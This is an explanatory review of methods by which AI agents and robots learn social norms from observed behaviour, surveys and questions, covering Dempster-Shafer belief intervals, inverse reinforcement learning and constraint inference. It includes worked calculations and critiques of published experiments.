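# Learning norms for AI agents from observed behaviour: belief functions, inverse reinforcement learning and their combination

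## What observed behaviour can show about norms

Norm learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how an artificial agent, such as a care robot or a software assistant, can find out what the people around it require, allow and forbid. Programmers can specify some of these norms in advance, but many are local and unwritten, so an agent has to learn them much as a new employee does, by watching and listening. In *NormGym*, a test environment for this ability, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an employee's first day at a care home. The newcomer has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks.

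Some researchers treat each thing the agent sees or hears as evidence for or against a particular norm, and use Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory, to keep a running record of how well the evidence supports it. Others use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means looking for the goals or forbidden options that would explain recorded behaviour. Both groups have to allow for the same behaviour having several possible causes, only some of which are norms.

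### Norms, habits and preferences

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that others in the community follow it too (normative demand). Normative demand separates norms from other regularities. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is a widespread preference because they do not demand it of one another. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Walking upright is nearly universal, but it is a habit explained by anatomical convenience rather than a norm.

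The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms more loosely, as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. The definitions agree that a norm is a group's standard for whether a behaviour is required, allowed or forbidden in a given context, and this is enough for most purposes.

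Authors disagree about sanctions, meaning observable punishments or rebukes that follow a violation. Li and colleagues include sanctions in their definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a norm can exist even if the community has never needed a sanction to uphold it. If Malle and colleagues are right, an agent that relies on rebukes to learn norms will miss some of them.

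In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that defining norms as rules prejudges how human minds store them, by assuming they are stored as something like sentences. She instead defines normativity by behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary. Her objection matters less to an engineer, since a machine can store a norm as a rule however people store it, but her definition is relevant here because an outsider can perceive all three behaviours. Heyes also points out that hardly anyone could put certain norms into words, such as how much eye contact to make with a superior, which limits what an agent can learn by asking.

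A norm assigns a deontic status to a behaviour. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) uses three mutually exclusive statuses: obligatory, impermissible (forbidden) and optional (neither of these). "Permissible" means only "not forbidden", so it covers both obligatory and optional behaviours. In a library, for example, returning a borrowed book and sitting down in the reading room are both permissible, but only sitting down is optional. Olson writes a norm as a status applied to a behaviour and a context, as in Imp(Yelling, InLibrary). The norm is active whenever its context holds, and it also applies to more specific behaviours, so this one forbids yelling loudly too.

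Context takes in the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present in which role, and the agent's own role. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they collected applied to one scene only. They describe this as initial research, and the exact figure probably depends on how finely one words the norms. Still, it suggests that an agent cannot carry much over from one room to the next. From this and similar findings they derive six things that a representation of norms should include:

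- the type of each norm, whether prescription, prohibition or permission;
- the context that activates it;
- an estimate of its prevalence in the community (for the norms people named most, rates ran from 94% down to 21% for the eighth);
- a degree of demand, since English already distinguishes what is "frowned upon" from what is "forbidden";
- a way to settle conflicts between norms, by violating the one with the weaker demand;
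- some organisation of the whole set, perhaps a network with widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge.

The prevalence of a behaviour and the demand for it usually rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. When a community's norms change, people sometimes keep demanding behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise. Nearly everyone may comply with a norm even when there is little demand for it, because complying benefits them. An agent that counts how often people do something therefore measures only prevalence, and must learn about demand in some other way.

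### From an act to a norm

Two equally common behaviours can have different sources. Malle and colleagues give the example of a warm day at the beach, where many people queue at the ice-cream stand because of a norm and many eat ice cream because they want to. A railing that forces customers into single file would add a third source, since they would then queue because they had no alternative. An observer who only counts people would record the same number in all these cases.

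Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, work out what an observer can conclude if nobody ever breaks a norm. Their algorithm first infers the goal behind an observed sequence of actions and marks those actions as definitely not prohibited. It then generates other plans that would have reached the same goal, and treats the steps that occur only in those plans as potential prohibitions. If someone is later seen taking one of these steps, the algorithm removes it from the potential prohibitions. For obligations, it starts with every possible obligation and removes any that an observed person did not fulfil.

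Their own illustration is a journey from Aberdeen to Paris under a prohibition on passing through London. Suppose a traveller goes through Amsterdam. On the assumption of perfect compliance, Amsterdam is allowed. London becomes a potential prohibition, and it stays one however many travellers go through Amsterdam, because the Amsterdam tickets may just be cheaper. Once violations are possible even the conclusion about Amsterdam weakens. The act then shows at most that this traveller took the route to be allowed, and perhaps only that the traveller did not care. (Oren and Meneguzzi describe an extension for societies where people sometimes break norms.)

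Malle and colleagues single out behaviour that disadvantages the person doing it as evidence of a norm. Everyone at an ice cream stand would rather order on arrival, so a norm probably explains why they wait in line. Behaviour is also more likely to reflect a norm if it benefits others or if people do it in much the same way, as they do when queuing but not when eating their ice cream. Human observers seem to reason similarly. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models norms as constraints shared by everyone in a social context, and finds that people separate the influence of norms from that of individual desires when they interpret what others do.

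### Behaviour as the pursuit of reward

To judge whether a person gave something up by behaving as they did, a learner needs a model of the options they had. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the person or agent who produced it is the demonstrator.

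A café with a short queue can be modelled as a small MDP. The states are the door, the back of the queue, the front of the queue, and being served. At the door, a customer can join the queue or cut in. Joining leads to the back, one wait leads to the front, and a second wait leads to being served. Cutting in leads straight to being served. Each action has a reward of −1, and being served has a reward of 10. Queueing gives a total reward of 10 − 3 = 7 and cutting in gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the optimal policy is to cut in.

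Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from trajectories and looks for a reward function that the demonstrator appears to pursue. Many reward functions can fit the same trajectories. For example, here are five possible explanations of why every customer in the café joins the queue.

| Account of the queueing | Change to the model | Queueing earns | Cutting in earns |
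|---|---|---|---|
| Mild norm against cutting in | penalty of 3 for cutting in | 7 | 6 |
| Severe norm against cutting in | penalty of 50 for cutting in | 7 | −41 |
| Customers enjoy the company | each wait adds 1.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Customers are indifferent | all rewards are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A railing blocks the counter | no action for cutting in | 7 | impossible |

Any penalty above 2 explains the trajectories, and multiplying all the rewards in a successful explanation by the same positive number gives another successful explanation. Observing a thousand more customers of the same kind would not rule out any row of the table, but observing different customers might. Suppose a customer is in a hurry, so each action reduces her total reward by 3. She would get 7 by cutting in and 1 by queueing. If she queues anyway, either the penalty is above 6 or she gets more than 3 from each wait. Forgone reward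 is therefore informative, and maximum-entropy constraint inference, a branch of IRL, turns this idea into a probability calculation.

The railing changes which actions are possible but not the rewards, so it needs separate treatment. A learner that is wrong about which actions are open to people could mistake a railing for a norm. Li and colleagues strictly separate feasibility from permission in their variant of the MDP, where the hidden norm is an unobserved part of the state. A forbidden move has its usual effect, but it also marks the offender with a red X visible to everyone. If the offender is the newcomer, the move also subtracts a fixed penalty from the task reward.

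Malle and colleagues grant that IRL can capture patterns of behaviour in specific contexts and perhaps degrees of demand. They object that without further enrichment it cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community, or norms for some people from norms for all. In a classroom, an IRL learner that observed the students would infer that the teacher was violating norms. A designer could probably fix that mistake by adding each person's role to the state description. Their more fundamental objection is that a learner with only a reward function can identify the best action but cannot represent whether the reason for it is a norm, a desire or a habit. It also cannot detect a conflict between two norms, because it has no separate norms to compare.

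### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory suits a learner that keeps a separate entry for each norm. Suppose the learner must judge whether talking in a reading room is permitted (P) or not permitted (N). A mass assignment distributes a total of 1 over the sets {P}, {N} and {P, N}. Mass on {P, N} is support that the evidence does not assign specifically to either answer. The belief in P is the total mass on sets that imply P, here just {P}. The plausibility of P is the total mass on sets that do not contradict P, here {P} and {P, N}, and it equals 1 minus the belief in N. The range from belief to plausibility is the uncertainty interval.

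With no evidence, all the mass is on {P, N}, so belief in P is 0, its plausibility is 1, and the interval is [0, 1]. Suppose a visitor then says that talking is fine, and the agent rates the remark as 0.9 reliable. The agent assigns 0.9 to {P} and leaves 0.1 on {P, N}, which makes the interval [0.9, 1]. The remaining 0.1 is uncommitted between P and N, so it does not count as support for N.

Suppose a second visitor, equally reliable, says that talking is not allowed. The standard way to merge the two statements is Dempster's rule of combination. It multiplies each mass from the first statement by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the answers that the two sets share, or discards the product if they share none. It then rescales the remaining masses to add up to 1. Here {P} and {N} share no answer, so their product, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, is discarded. This leaves 0.09 on {P},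 0.09 on {N} and 0.01 on {P, N}, and dividing by 0.19 gives 0.474, 0.474 and 0.053. The interval for P is about [0.474, 0.526]. If each visitor were only 0.3 reliable, it would be about [0.231, 0.769].

An agent that starts from even odds and can report only a single probability would report 0.5 in all of these balanced cases, including the one where it knows nothing. Intervals distinguish these cases, which call for different next steps. An agent with the interval [0, 1] should go and look, or ask somebody. For an agent with [0.474, 0.526], more remarks of the same kind will probably not help. Either the group is divided, or "the reading room" is too broad a context and people are allowed to talk at the desk but not at the tables.

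A narrow interval around 0.5 for P means that strong evidence points both ways, not that the norm is mild. It also differs from a value of 0.5 on the scale of demand that Malle and colleagues mention, where 0 stands for prohibited, 1 for prescribed and 0.5 for a definite judgement that the action is permitted.

The method has two weaknesses. Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but ten customers who each copied the person in front don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence for a queueing norm. The method also requires someone or something to assign the masses, and the 0.9 above was only a judgment of reliability. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle propose an algorithm that learns such intervals from data.

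### The evidence within a learner's reach

People's actions are the most plentiful evidence of norms. They show which prescriptions people follow, but they show less about prohibitions, because someone who complies with a prohibition usually does nothing that an observer could notice.

Sanctions fill much of that gap. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) gives the example of a mother who shakes her head just after her child yells in a shop. The behaviour and the response together are evidence for a norm. The sharpness of a rebuke is also some evidence about demand. Approval is less useful, because people rarely praise mere compliance, such as standing in line. But sanctions are scarcest where people behave best. Oren and Meneguzzi raise this objection to methods that learn from violations, which is why their method learns from compliant behaviour instead.

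Normative testimony, a statement that a behaviour is required, allowed or forbidden, is more direct than observed behaviour. A single sentence or a sign on the wall can specify the behaviour and how strongly it is demanded. Malle and colleagues note that signs are rare and spoken instructions possibly rarer, and that both leave much of the context unstated. Some speakers will also try to mislead the agent. Olson bases his theory on testimony and allows for ambiguous and unreliable speakers. He leaves learning from rewards and from watching other agents to future work.

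An agent can also learn norms by trial and error. Malle and colleagues would prefer that it not experiment on people, and they doubt that virtual training worlds are an easy alternative, since building one may be as hard as building in the norms from the start. Yet current language models seem to rely on trial and error. Li and colleagues placed models in simulated cafés, shops and similar places, each with one of 50 arbitrary norms that no model could have known beforehand, and let them interact for 200 steps. The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' compliant behaviour.

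In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another social group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but kept the belief until it was penalised for a move of its own. Sanctions in this environment are immediate and public, so each unpunished move proved that the prohibition did not exist.

The same model finished its task without any violation in 44.0% of test episodes, and in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% without being told the norm. Human participants reached 88.0%, but this overstates their typical performance because it uses the best performance seen on each of 25 norms. Most participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and learning from their own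 mistakes.

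## Learning library and boardroom norms with belief intervals

In 2017 Sarathy and colleagues published an algorithm that gives each norm its own Dempster-Shafer interval and adjusts the interval after each piece of evidence. They tested it on what people may do in a library and in a boardroom, using survey answers as the evidence. The update is simple enough to work through by hand. An interval's position roughly follows the share of favourable answers, but its width is the same whether people agree or not.

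### How the agent stores a norm

Each entry has a deontic operator (obligatory, forbidden or permissible), a context, an action or state, and an interval [α, β], where α is the belief that the norm holds and β is its plausibility. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the format with five invented entries for a library.

| Norm in the library | Interval |
|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] |
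| Reading is permissible | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] |

They take the centre of an interval as the agent's best estimate of whether the norm applies, and its width as a sign of how much evidence the agent has. They conclude that the agent has strong support for believing that talking is not obligatory, and little evidence either way about whether it is forbidden. But both intervals are 0.3 wide, which should indicate similar amounts of evidence, so the example does not quite fit their interpretation.

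The format can't represent degrees of demand because it uses one operator for every grade of prohibition. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, however, reports four studies in which people ranked such grades consistently. Malle and colleagues mention a later proposal that instead puts the interval around an estimate of demand and uses the interval's width to represent prevalence.

The agent learns one norm frame at a time, meaning a set of norms with the same context and the same operator, such as the two library prohibitions in the table. It receives evidence as data instances, each of which names a source (a patron, a librarian, a sign near the entrance) and marks every norm in the frame with 1 if the source endorses it, 0 if the source rejects it, or a symbol if the source's position is unknown. Each instance also includes a mass for the source's reliability, which covers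 how reliably the source's context was detected. This format is attractive partly because it records signs, remarks and observed acts in the same way and doesn't require prior probabilities.

### The update by hand

For each norm N and each new data instance d, the algorithm takes a weighted average of what the agent believed before and what d implies:

new Bel(N) = p₁ × old Bel(N) + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

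new Pl(N) = p₁ × old Pl(N) + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ are not negative and add up to 1. The conditional terms come from a formula by Fagin and Halpern:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Here N ∩ d is the part of d in which the norm holds, and d \ N is the part in which it fails. The formula for plausibility is the same with Bel and Pl swapped on the right-hand side. If the source has answered yes or no about every norm, one of the two parts is always empty. The conditional belief and plausibility are then both 1 if the answer was yes and both 0 if it was no.

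The update came out of research on combining sensor data. *Conditioning and updating evidence* (Kulasekere, Premaratne and colleagues, 2004) proposed a linear combination of old and conditional evidence, with weights that reflect the "inertia" of the agent's existing evidence. *Evidence Filtering* (Dewasurendra, Bauer and Premaratne, 2007) applied conditional beliefs to streams of readings from several kinds of sensor. Sarathy and colleagues cite this paper as their source. Scheutz had also worked with Wickramarathne, Premaratne and colleagues on a related update for "soft" evidence in battlefield and homeland security applications. Unlike Dempster's rule of combination, a weighted average produces no conflicting mass that has to be discarded.

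Suppose p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, and an agent that knows nothing about libraries asks three patrons whether talking is permissible there. The first two say yes and the third says no.

| Evidence | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First patron: yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 |
| Second patron: yes | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 0.64 |
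| Third patron: no | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.288 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.512 |

Each answer multiplies the interval's width by p₁ = 0.8, because it multiplies both ends by p₁ and then adds the same amount to each, 0.2 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the third patron had said yes, the interval would have been [0.488, 1], which is also 0.512 wide. After n answers the width is p₁ⁿ, whatever the answers were.

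Sarathy and colleagues write that the interval reflects both the quality and the consistency of the evidence, but its width cannot reflect consistency. An agent that asks more questions whenever an interval is wide would therefore ask the same number in a unanimous group as in a divided one.

The agent can still recover disagreement from the position of the interval. Dividing belief by one minus the width gives a weighted share of yes answers, here 0.288 / 0.488 = 0.59. This is lower than the plain share of two thirds because later answers count for more. If the refusal comes before the two endorsements, the interval is [0.36, 0.872] and the weighted share is 0.74. This sensitivity to order is useful if a group's norms are changing, but a drawback if the order is accidental. The centre of the interval is a poorer guide because it starts at 0.5 and moves away slowly, reaching only 0.744 after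 three unanimous endorsements.

Sarathy and colleagues set aside unknown verdicts when they describe the algorithm, but these verdicts matter to anyone who wants to use the formula. If a source says nothing about a norm, the conditional interval is [0, 1]. Updating with that interval changes [0.288, 0.8] to about [0.230, 0.84], so the source's silence would make the agent less certain. A designer can prevent this by setting p₂ to 0 for unknown verdicts.

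The other consequence is that a yes from a barely reliable source still counts as a full 1, because the source's mass cancels out of the conditional terms whenever it is above zero. To make reliability matter, the designer has to build it into p₂, say 0.3 for a librarian and 0.05 for a small child. The published test weights all survey participants equally, so it does not use this feature.

The algorithm also scales poorly. It represents each source's answers as a string of ones and zeros and treats every possible string as a separate hypothesis. A frame of k norms therefore has 2ᵏ hypotheses: 64 for six norms, 16,384 for fourteen, and over a billion for thirty. Dempster-Shafer theory allows mass on any set of hypotheses, so even six norms give 2⁶⁴ possible sets.

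A joint frame of this kind can record dependencies between norms, for instance that people who object to talking also object to yelling. But the published results are separate intervals for each norm, and when the answers are complete, each interval depends only on its previous value and the new verdict. Storing two numbers per norm, or 28 for a frame of fourteen norms, would then give the same intervals. However, an agent that stored only these numbers could not infer a ban on yelling from a ban on talking.

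### What people named and what they accepted

The evidence came from two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 100 participants each looked at four pictures of ordinary scenes and typed what one is allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do. In the second, 360 participants judged 14 actions for each of four scenes. Seven were the actions people had named most often for that scene, and the other seven were among those named most often for other scenes.

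When only the seven actions that people named most often for each scene were counted, 95% of prescribed actions and 84% of permitted actions belonged to a single scene. These percentages describe the actions that come to mind, but people may accept many others that they would not think to mention.

The companion paper, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), supports this. Participants accepted 97.2% of the permitted actions that came from the scene in front of them and 66.1% of those imported from other scenes (43% in the library and 75% on the jogging path). Walking, for example, was not in the library's top seven, yet 91% of participants said it was allowed there. So an agent that applied one room's common permissions in another would be right more often than the 84% suggests, but still wrong often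 enough to need a separate record for each room.

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, a later account of the same tasks and scenes, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) found that prohibitions were less specific to a scene than prescriptions. They used the ten norms that people named most often, and 87.5% of the prescriptions were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. People also named fewer prohibitions (an average of 4.95 each, against 6.37 prescriptions), agreed on them less, and took longer to recognise them.

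Malle and colleagues favour the explanation that people recall a prohibition mainly when they consider doing the thing it forbids. A particular beach may need an explicit rule about nudity, because some beaches allow it, but no beach needs one about murder. If they are right, an agent will learn more about prohibitions by asking whether it may do a particular thing than by asking what is forbidden. Both 2017 tests of the algorithm used only permissions, so its performance on prohibitions is unknown.

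### An agent that misjudges where it is

For the main test, Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that move from the general area of a library into a boardroom. Each agent had six permissions to learn in each place. Reading, listening, talking and walking appeared in both, but the survey had data on using computers only for the library and on drinking only for the boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which context it was in. Agent 2 was sure at the beginning and the end but unsure near the threshold, where it attributed its observations to both contexts in different degrees.

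The table gives some of the final intervals, next to the share of survey participants who said yes.

| Permission | Share saying yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
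| Reading in the library | 1.0 | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Agent 1 kept the two contexts apart and correctly stayed at [0, 1] where it had no data. All ten of its other intervals contain the survey share, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because the arithmetic nearly guarantees it. For an interval of width w, belief is (1 − w) times the weighted share of yes answers and plausibility is belief plus w, so the weighted share always lies between them. The unweighted survey share could fall outside only if the order of the answers was lopsided.

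Agent 1's intervals also confirm that the width of an interval does not reflect how much people disagree. Everyone accepted reading in the library and opinion was split on talking there, yet both intervals are 0.37 wide. All ten widths lie between 0.36 and 0.38. A constant p₂ of about 1/30 would produce roughly this width after 30 answers, the number of participants per scene in the companion test.

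Agent 2's result for talking in the library is the most worrying in the paper, because its interval is narrower than Agent 1's but lies entirely above the survey share. Everyone approves of talking in the boardroom, and some of that approval was counted in the library entry at the threshold. This raised the estimate and, by adding more answers, narrowed the interval. Six of Agent 2's ten intervals missed the survey share. Three missed by 0.03 or less, but the interval for walking in the library missed by 0.24.

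Sarathy and colleagues had predicted the narrowing. They had also predicted that an agent less sure of its context would be less certain about the norms, but the opposite happened for the four actions found in both places. Agent 2, which was less sure of its context, had intervals about 0.22 wide, while Agent 1's were about 0.37 wide. Agent 2 also formed beliefs about drinking in the library, although it had no library data on drinking.

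They suggest that agents could catch such errors by comparing intervals, and could count as agreeing if the intervals overlap. The two agents agree about talking in the library by that test, since both intervals include the range from 0.57 to 0.64. They also suggest comparing an agent's intervals with survey results from people. This would expose the error, but an agent with access to such results would have less need to learn the norms.

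One possible repair is to leave part of the support uncommitted when the agent is unsure of the context. Suppose the agent from the worked example has the interval [0.288, 0.8] and sees an endorsement that has only an even chance of belonging to the library. Entering it in full, as [1, 1], would move the interval to about [0.430, 0.84]. Entering it as [0.5, 1] gives about [0.330, 0.84], which is hardly narrower than before. A misfiled endorsement still raises the estimate, but it no longer makes the agent much more confident.

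Malle and colleagues focus on how the robot recognises its context. A designer could restrict the robot to a domain with few contexts, such as a nursing home, and give it reliable indicators for each. Or the robot could do without an overall context and let particular features, such as a person giving a speech, activate particular norms. They also suggest using the norms that seem to apply as clues to the context. This seems risky for a beginner like Agent 2, because its mistaken norms would help to confirm its mistake about the room.

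### Survey answers are not observations

Sarathy and colleagues describe their agents as learning from observation, but the agents received a series of answers to the question "Is this action permitted here?" These answers are directly about the norm, cover every action in the frame, and can be "no". Someone watching a real library doesn't get such answers.

To connect the two, they propose that a person who is quiet in the library can count as endorsing the norm of being quiet there. The experiments do not test this extra assumption. With ten people chatting at the checkout desk and fifty others reading in silence, each chatting visitor would endorse "talking is permissible". If the agent treats the silent readers as unknown and skips them, the weights used earlier give an interval of about [0.893, 1], although 58% of the survey participants said that talking was not allowed. The agent could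 instead count every silent reader as a vote against talking, but by the same logic those readers would also be voting against using computers and checking out books, which they are not doing either.

Violations are also a problem, because the endorsement assumption counts them as support for the behaviour. In the paper's introductory story, a child runs alongside the library stacks, which would count as support for running there. Sarathy and colleagues list frowns and signs among the cues that a human newcomer would use, and either could supply the missing zeros, but the test includes neither. Behaviour also can't distinguish the operators, since a reader's silence is equally strong evidence for "quiet is permissible" and "quiet is obligatory".

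The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can turn a stream of yes and no answers into separate running averages for each context. In *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, Sarathy (2019) still describes his problem as learning norms by observing varied sources.

### A robot that asks

A robot can avoid having to interpret behaviour by asking people directly. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) did this with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a camera and a voice. An experimenter drove it through ten locations at Penn State University, two each of five kinds: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. At each location, the robot filmed for 20 seconds while turning its head, and a pretrained neural network converted the images into lists of numbers. The robot compared these with stored averages for the kinds of place it already knew, then guessed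 which of those kinds the place was, or that it was new.

The robot guessed right for four out of five places of a new kind and four out of five of a known kind. The experimenter then typed in the correct label, so none of the robot's recognition errors could affect the norms it learned. The study therefore does not show how the robot would cope with Agent 2's difficulty.

Next the robot asked up to three randomly chosen yes/no questions, each about whether it was allowed to do one of six things there: talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch (take pictures with its camera) or walk. Ayub and Wagner set the limit to avoid annoying people and chose the number arbitrarily. The experimenter typed the answers, basing them on earlier norm studies rather than asking people who used the rooms.

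Ayub and Wagner reuse the norm format, but their robot's intervals follow a different rule from the 2017 update. A first yes sets the interval to [1, 1] and a first no sets it to [0, 0]. A contrary answer at a second location of the same kind then widens it. For example, the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permissible in the first library but was permissible in the second, so the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Under the 2017 update, an interval of zero width stays at zero width whatever answers follow. Width therefore indicates contradictory answers in Ayub and Wagner's system but a shortage of answers under the 2017 update, so a robot that received norms from both could not compare them.

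The table of learned norms has 24 entries. Of these, 18 are completely certain and 6 have a width of 0.5. The robot could ask at most 30 questions, three at each of ten locations. Each entry took at least one question and the 6 wide ones took a second, which accounts for all 30. (The text says that the robot never asked about watching in the library, but the table has an entry for it, and the count of questions supports the table.) Every certain entry therefore comes from one answer, and every time the robot asked about the same norm twice, the second answer contradicted the first. Even if people answer correctly, as Ayub and Wagner assume, the contradictions suggest that "library" or "classroom" is too coarse a context, and that starting at full certainty after one answer is a mistake. The 2017 update would have started with less certainty, at [0, 0.8] for a no with the weights used above.

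The study shows that a robot can recognise a place, attach norms to it and keep earlier norms while learning new ones. This took about a minute per location, plus ten seconds of questions. Ayub and Wagner left for future work how the robot would use those norms to choose actions.

### Politeness norms and recent successors

Wen, Siddiqui and Williams used the 2017 algorithm itself to learn politeness norms in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*. In a restaurant, "Could I have some noodles?" is literally a question, but the speaker wants noodles. A robot has to infer the right intention from each sentence in each situation. In a laboratory, 37 participants imagined being in a restaurant or at a friend's house, either as a waiter or not, and picked out what a speaker might mean. Each did this for two situations, giving 74 sets of answers.

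The intervals are again narrower for norms with more answers. Two norms that did not depend on the situation, with 74 answers each, ended with intervals 0.08 wide, while four norms that depended on either the place or the role, with about 37 answers each, ended with intervals between 0.24 and 0.29 wide. A p₂ of about 1/30 roughly reproduces these widths, as it does for Agent 1.

Wen and colleagues then kept only the norms whose interval was centred above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 left 115 norms and one of 0.81 left six. This procedure penalises norms with little data, because the centre moves away from 0.5 slowly. The norms that depended on both place and role had at most 20 answers each. None of them passed the higher threshold, and if the weights were the same for them, none could have, because unanimous agreement among 20 people would have put the centre at about 0.75. Dividing belief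 by one minus the width before applying the threshold would remove this bias, and the agent could still use the width to decide when to ask for clarification.

*Reading the Room* (2026) pursues the same aim with language models, which join a group as newcomers and have to work out a hidden norm of conversation. For each established member, the newcomer writes down what that member seems to believe the norm is. It also rates how far the member is passing the norm on and enforcing it, each as none, weak or strong, and notes what it is still unsure about. This record is richer than a 1 or a 0 because it separates following a norm from demanding that others follow it. However, the newcomer has no fixed rule for combining the notes, so nobody can check the result by hand as they can with the 2017 update.

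In the test environment of Li and colleagues, the model carries forward one hypothesis about the norm with one confidence rating. Unlike an interval, a single rating does not distinguish limited evidence from conflicting evidence. Research on robots and assistants that learn from instruction has also continued. For example, the assistant in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) learns privacy norms from statements such as "You must share my likes about AI."

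The library and boardroom would no longer be a good test for such models, which have probably read a great deal about how to behave in both. *NormAct* (2026) uses that kind of knowledge. It gives a model a first-person view of a scene and an ordinary goal, without mentioning any norm, and scores whether the model's plan respects one anyway, for example by waiting in a queue or turning off a tap. A good score could come from training alone. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tries to separate attention to local rules from reliance on prior custom. It reverses the rules and scoring in 11 episodes with household-specific rules, then checks whether models that passed under the original rules also pass under the reversed ones. The same method could test a learner that watches or asks, for example by placing it in a library where everyone is expected to talk.

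## Inferring constraints from the rewards people forgo

Constraint inference, a branch of IRL, offers another way to interpret the silence of the readers in the library. It first estimates what they would probably have done if everything had been allowed. Their silence is evidence of a norm against talking, but only to the extent that they would otherwise have talked.

Much of the later work builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). Scobee and Sastry assume that the learner already has an MDP for the task, including its reward function, and must infer only which states, actions or features of a situation the demonstrators had to avoid. The earlier *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) also takes the objective as known. Its method samples trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated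 ones and infers that something along them must be forbidden. Scobee and Sastry added a way to rank the possible constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations.

### How ten walkers support a ban

Scobee and Sastry assume that people prefer higher rewards but do not always choose the best option. Under a set of constraints C, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise.

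Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that C leaves possible, so the probabilities add up to 1. This probability model is the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, and it holds exactly only if every action has only one possible outcome. The likelihood of several independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities.

Constraints cannot change the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories, so they affect the likelihood in only two ways. If C forbids any demonstrated trajectory, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise, the likelihood rises as C forbids more of what people would probably have done without it. If the forbidden trajectories would have had a total probability of q without C, then C raises the log-likelihood of N demonstrations by −N ln(1 − q). The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids the most probable set of trajectories without forbidding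 any demonstration.

Suppose people can reach a gate by crossing a lawn, for a reward of −4, or by following a path around it, for a reward of −6. Without a ban on crossing, a walker crosses the lawn with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 and takes the path with probability 0.12. If ten walkers all take the path, the log-likelihood of their choices is about −21.3 without a ban and 0 with one, so these choices are about 1.7 billion times as probable if there is a ban.

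If the path's penalty is only 2, compared with 4 for the lawn, most people would take the path even without a ban. The same ten walks then raise the log-likelihood of a ban by only 1.3, which multiplies the likelihood by 3.6. In the table, the path's penalty varies and the lawn's stays at 4.

| Cost of the path | Chance of crossing if allowed | Support for a ban from ten walkers on the path |
|---|---|---|
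| 9 | 0.99 | 50.1 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

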